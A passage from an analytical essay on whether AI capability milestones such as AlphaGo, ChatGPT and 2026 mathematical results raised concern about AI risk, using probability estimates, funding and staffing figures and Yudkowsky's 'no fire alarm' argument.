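In other words, out of 100 imaginary histories, 55 show no rise, and ideas and endorsements caused the wave in 40 of those.

Suppose saturation and lag make a flat response much less surprising under the capability explanation, raising the 30% to 60%. The result becomes 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%, only a little above the initial 50%.

The starting point matters as well. The next table repeats the calculation for people who begin with different opinions.

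| Initial belief that ideas and endorsements caused the wave | Belief after no rise, using 30% | Belief after no rise, using 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 31% |
| 50% | 73% | 57% |
| 75% | 89% | 80% |

Someone who began by strongly favouring the capability explanation would still favour it, though only just if they used the 30% figure.

Poor records have much the same effect as saturation and lag. Suppose the capability explanation gives a 70% chance of a rise, but the surviving records would show a rise only 60% of the time. The chance of seeing no rise is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. Under the ideas-and-endorsement explanation, that chance also increases, from 80% to 88%, and the final probability is 60%.

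The findings on the press, donations, new researchers and stated reasons are not independent, so repeating the calculation for each and multiplying the results would overstate the evidence. With the weaker inputs, four independent findings of no rise would raise a 50% belief to 76%. But the same saturation that kept donors from reacting could have kept researchers from reacting too, in which case the four findings together might be little stronger evidence than one.

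The example also leaves out the possibility that the wave needed both progress in AI and new arguments from respected people. The match supplied only the progress, so someone who believes this might give a 70% chance of no rise in concern. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the lack of a rise puts ideas and endorsements alone at 44%, the combination at 39% and capability news alone at 17%. The match is moderate evidence against the view that capability news was enough, but it does little to show whether ideas and endorsements were enough.

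### ChatGPT as a comparison

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It is a useful comparison because, unlike AlphaGo, which could only play Go, it could write essays and computer code and discuss almost any subject, and anyone with an internet connection could try it.

The number of press articles about AI rose about sixfold. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Musk, Russell and Bengio signed it, as they had signed FLI's much milder letter in 2015. Later that year Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The United States also set up an institute that year, whereas neither government had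 done anything similar after AlphaGo.

The field's own growth is harder to interpret.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups doing technical safety research | 9 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| New groups doing policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Grants for AI governance ($m) | 3.6 | 10.3 | 18.4 | |
| New papers using the vocabulary of AI safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 |

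ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so nearly everything in the 2022 column came before it. The number of papers grew by about a fifth in 2022 and more than doubled in 2023, which is consistent with a strong response to ChatGPT, though some of that growth probably came from the general boom in research on language models. New policy groups also became more common. But fewer technical groups started in 2023 than in 2022, and growth in governance grants slowed, from almost tripling in 2022 to a factor of 1.8 in 2023. Comparing only 2021 with 2023 would therefore attribute to ChatGPT growth that began before its release.

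The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT came out. FTX's charitable fund had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. This money raised the 2022 total and was missing in 2023, so comparing total donations could hide a real response to ChatGPT by other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of the field, gave $18.1 million in 2022 and $42.3 million in 2023. The increase could be a response to ChatGPT, an attempt to replace what FTX had promised, or both.

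Estimates of staff numbers suggest the same thing as the evidence from the policy groups. The field had an estimated 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled while non-technical staff grew fivefold, as one might expect if ChatGPT mainly affected governments and the public. But the two totals come from different lists of organisations, so some of the apparent growth may be due to better counting.

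These estimates can't show when in those years people joined, or whether any joined after AlphaGo. The later version assumes that every organisation has always been the size it is now, so it counts 30 technical safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began.

Despite these complications, the events of 2023 show that capability news can raise concern about AI. They also weaken the argument that AlphaGo had little effect because everyone open to persuasion had already been persuaded. If that were true, ChatGPT should have had few people left to reach. Some of the people it reached may have been a new audience, but that hardly applies to the British and American governments, which had looked at AI in 2016 and reached much calmer conclusions. The narrowness of Go looks like a better explanation for the weak response to AlphaGo.

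The reaction to ChatGPT also depended on work done during and after the earlier wave. FLI already existed to write the letter, Russell and others had spent years making the case, and governments could hire staff from established safety organisations. This fits the combined explanation, but advocates and arguments were also available in March 2016, so they can't fully explain the difference between the two cases.

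### Changed forecasts and new money

A recent case shows why the effect of capability news may not appear in funding records at all. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, described changing his mind about superintelligence. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he thought AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

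A major reason was the models' progress in mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel granted that these systems were better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep new questions. He thought this mattered less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, and where persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas can help a great deal.

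Patel's account closely fits the capability explanation, because he changed his mind within three months and named results as the cause. But he changed a forecast, and someone who accepts the same forecast would become a new safety donor only if they also thought that such systems would be dangerous and that money could make them less so.

Jurkovic (2026) went further in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* and drew practical conclusions. He put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argued that most non-technical people in AI safety were pursuing plans that would take too long to work, and he wanted them to press the laboratories, California or the federal government for a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months.

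If they followed this advice, AI news would have changed the field's work a great deal without adding money or staff. Budgets and headcounts are a poor way to detect such effects. AlphaGo may have had a small effect of this kind in 2017, when MIRI cited it among the reasons for expecting AGI sooner.

### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Yudkowsky had a more general reason to expect that no milestone would make people agree on the need to act. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People were trying to look calm while checking whether the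 others looked worried.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets people leave without fear of looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that there would be plenty of signs that AGI was coming but no equivalent of a fire alarm. People could dispute every sign short of AGI itself, and those waiting for a clear one would wait until it was too late.

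He gave several reasons. Experts can feel that a technology is decades away until shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they built a plane that flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels with current tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

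Yudkowsky also suspected that most confident claims that AGI was distant were not based on any definite model of progress. At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

This may help explain why AlphaGo changed so few minds, even among people it surprised. A milestone can't disprove a forecast nobody made, and people who never said what would count as a warning can decide afterwards that Go wasn't one. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about whether Go was a warning sign. One had kept Go on a mental list of signs that the end was near, and became far more worried when AlphaGo won. Another had only heard that Go would take ten more years, and asked who had ever called it a sign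 of anything.

His argument is also relevant to the 2014–2015 wave. If people were holding back for fear of looking foolish, they needed permission to worry more than they needed evidence. Yudkowsky described Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence* as "heaving a rock through the Overton Window", the range of opinions people can voice without embarrassment. Peter, the blogger, similarly thought Bostrom had made the subject respectable.

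Progress in AI could still have contributed to the concern of 2014–2015 by causing worry that people kept to themselves until 2014. But by March 2016 it was much safer to express such worry in public, so new worry about AlphaGo should have been easier to see, and there was little of it.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in 2017, when he already knew how people had reacted to AlphaGo, so the match can't count as a successful prediction. The events of 2026 are a fairer test. That November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that no other mathematical result had been so widely named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He wrote that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected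 the proof in 2035.

Yudkowsky was right that even a sign people had named beforehand would remain open to argument. The proof was well placed to be a fire alarm, if any result could be one. Yet three days later, Snider (2026) accepted in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that very capable AI was close, but argued that people should not become more pessimistic about the outcome. He thought it lucky that AI had become superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world, and he hoped that similar systems could now do safety research. A reader replied that this was good news only if there was a lasting solution to alignment for them to find.

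People still did not agree on dates either, but agreement may matter less than he thought. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Ege Erdil, who saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

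The response to ChatGPT is the best evidence against the stronger parts of Yudkowsky's argument. He expected people and institutions that had put the problem off to keep doing so when the next sign came. In 2016 the American and British governments saw no need for a large safety programme, but in 2023 both were setting up AI safety institutes. Many people had stopped putting the problem off by then, although there was still no general agreement and the laboratories kept training larger models after the March 2023 letter asked them to stop.

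Grace (2021), who runs AI Impacts, offered a less absolute version of the theory. She thinks people act on risks less when others are watching, but that on average this slows a response rather than preventing one until an alarm sounds. Governments and the public came to treat climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons as serious dangers without any single moment when worry became acceptable.

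The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a gradual change of this kind in his own views on AI risk. He wrote that ten years earlier it had been far from obvious that known methods would work so well on so many problems merely by running on faster computers with more data. One of his examples was a program that beat all humans at Go without learning from any human game, which describes AlphaGo Zero. Many of the AI researchers he trusted most had also moved towards thinking that "maybe we should start worrying". AlphaGo's successor contributed to his concern, but years later and along with many other results, so comparing early 2016 with late 2016 could not have detected its effect.
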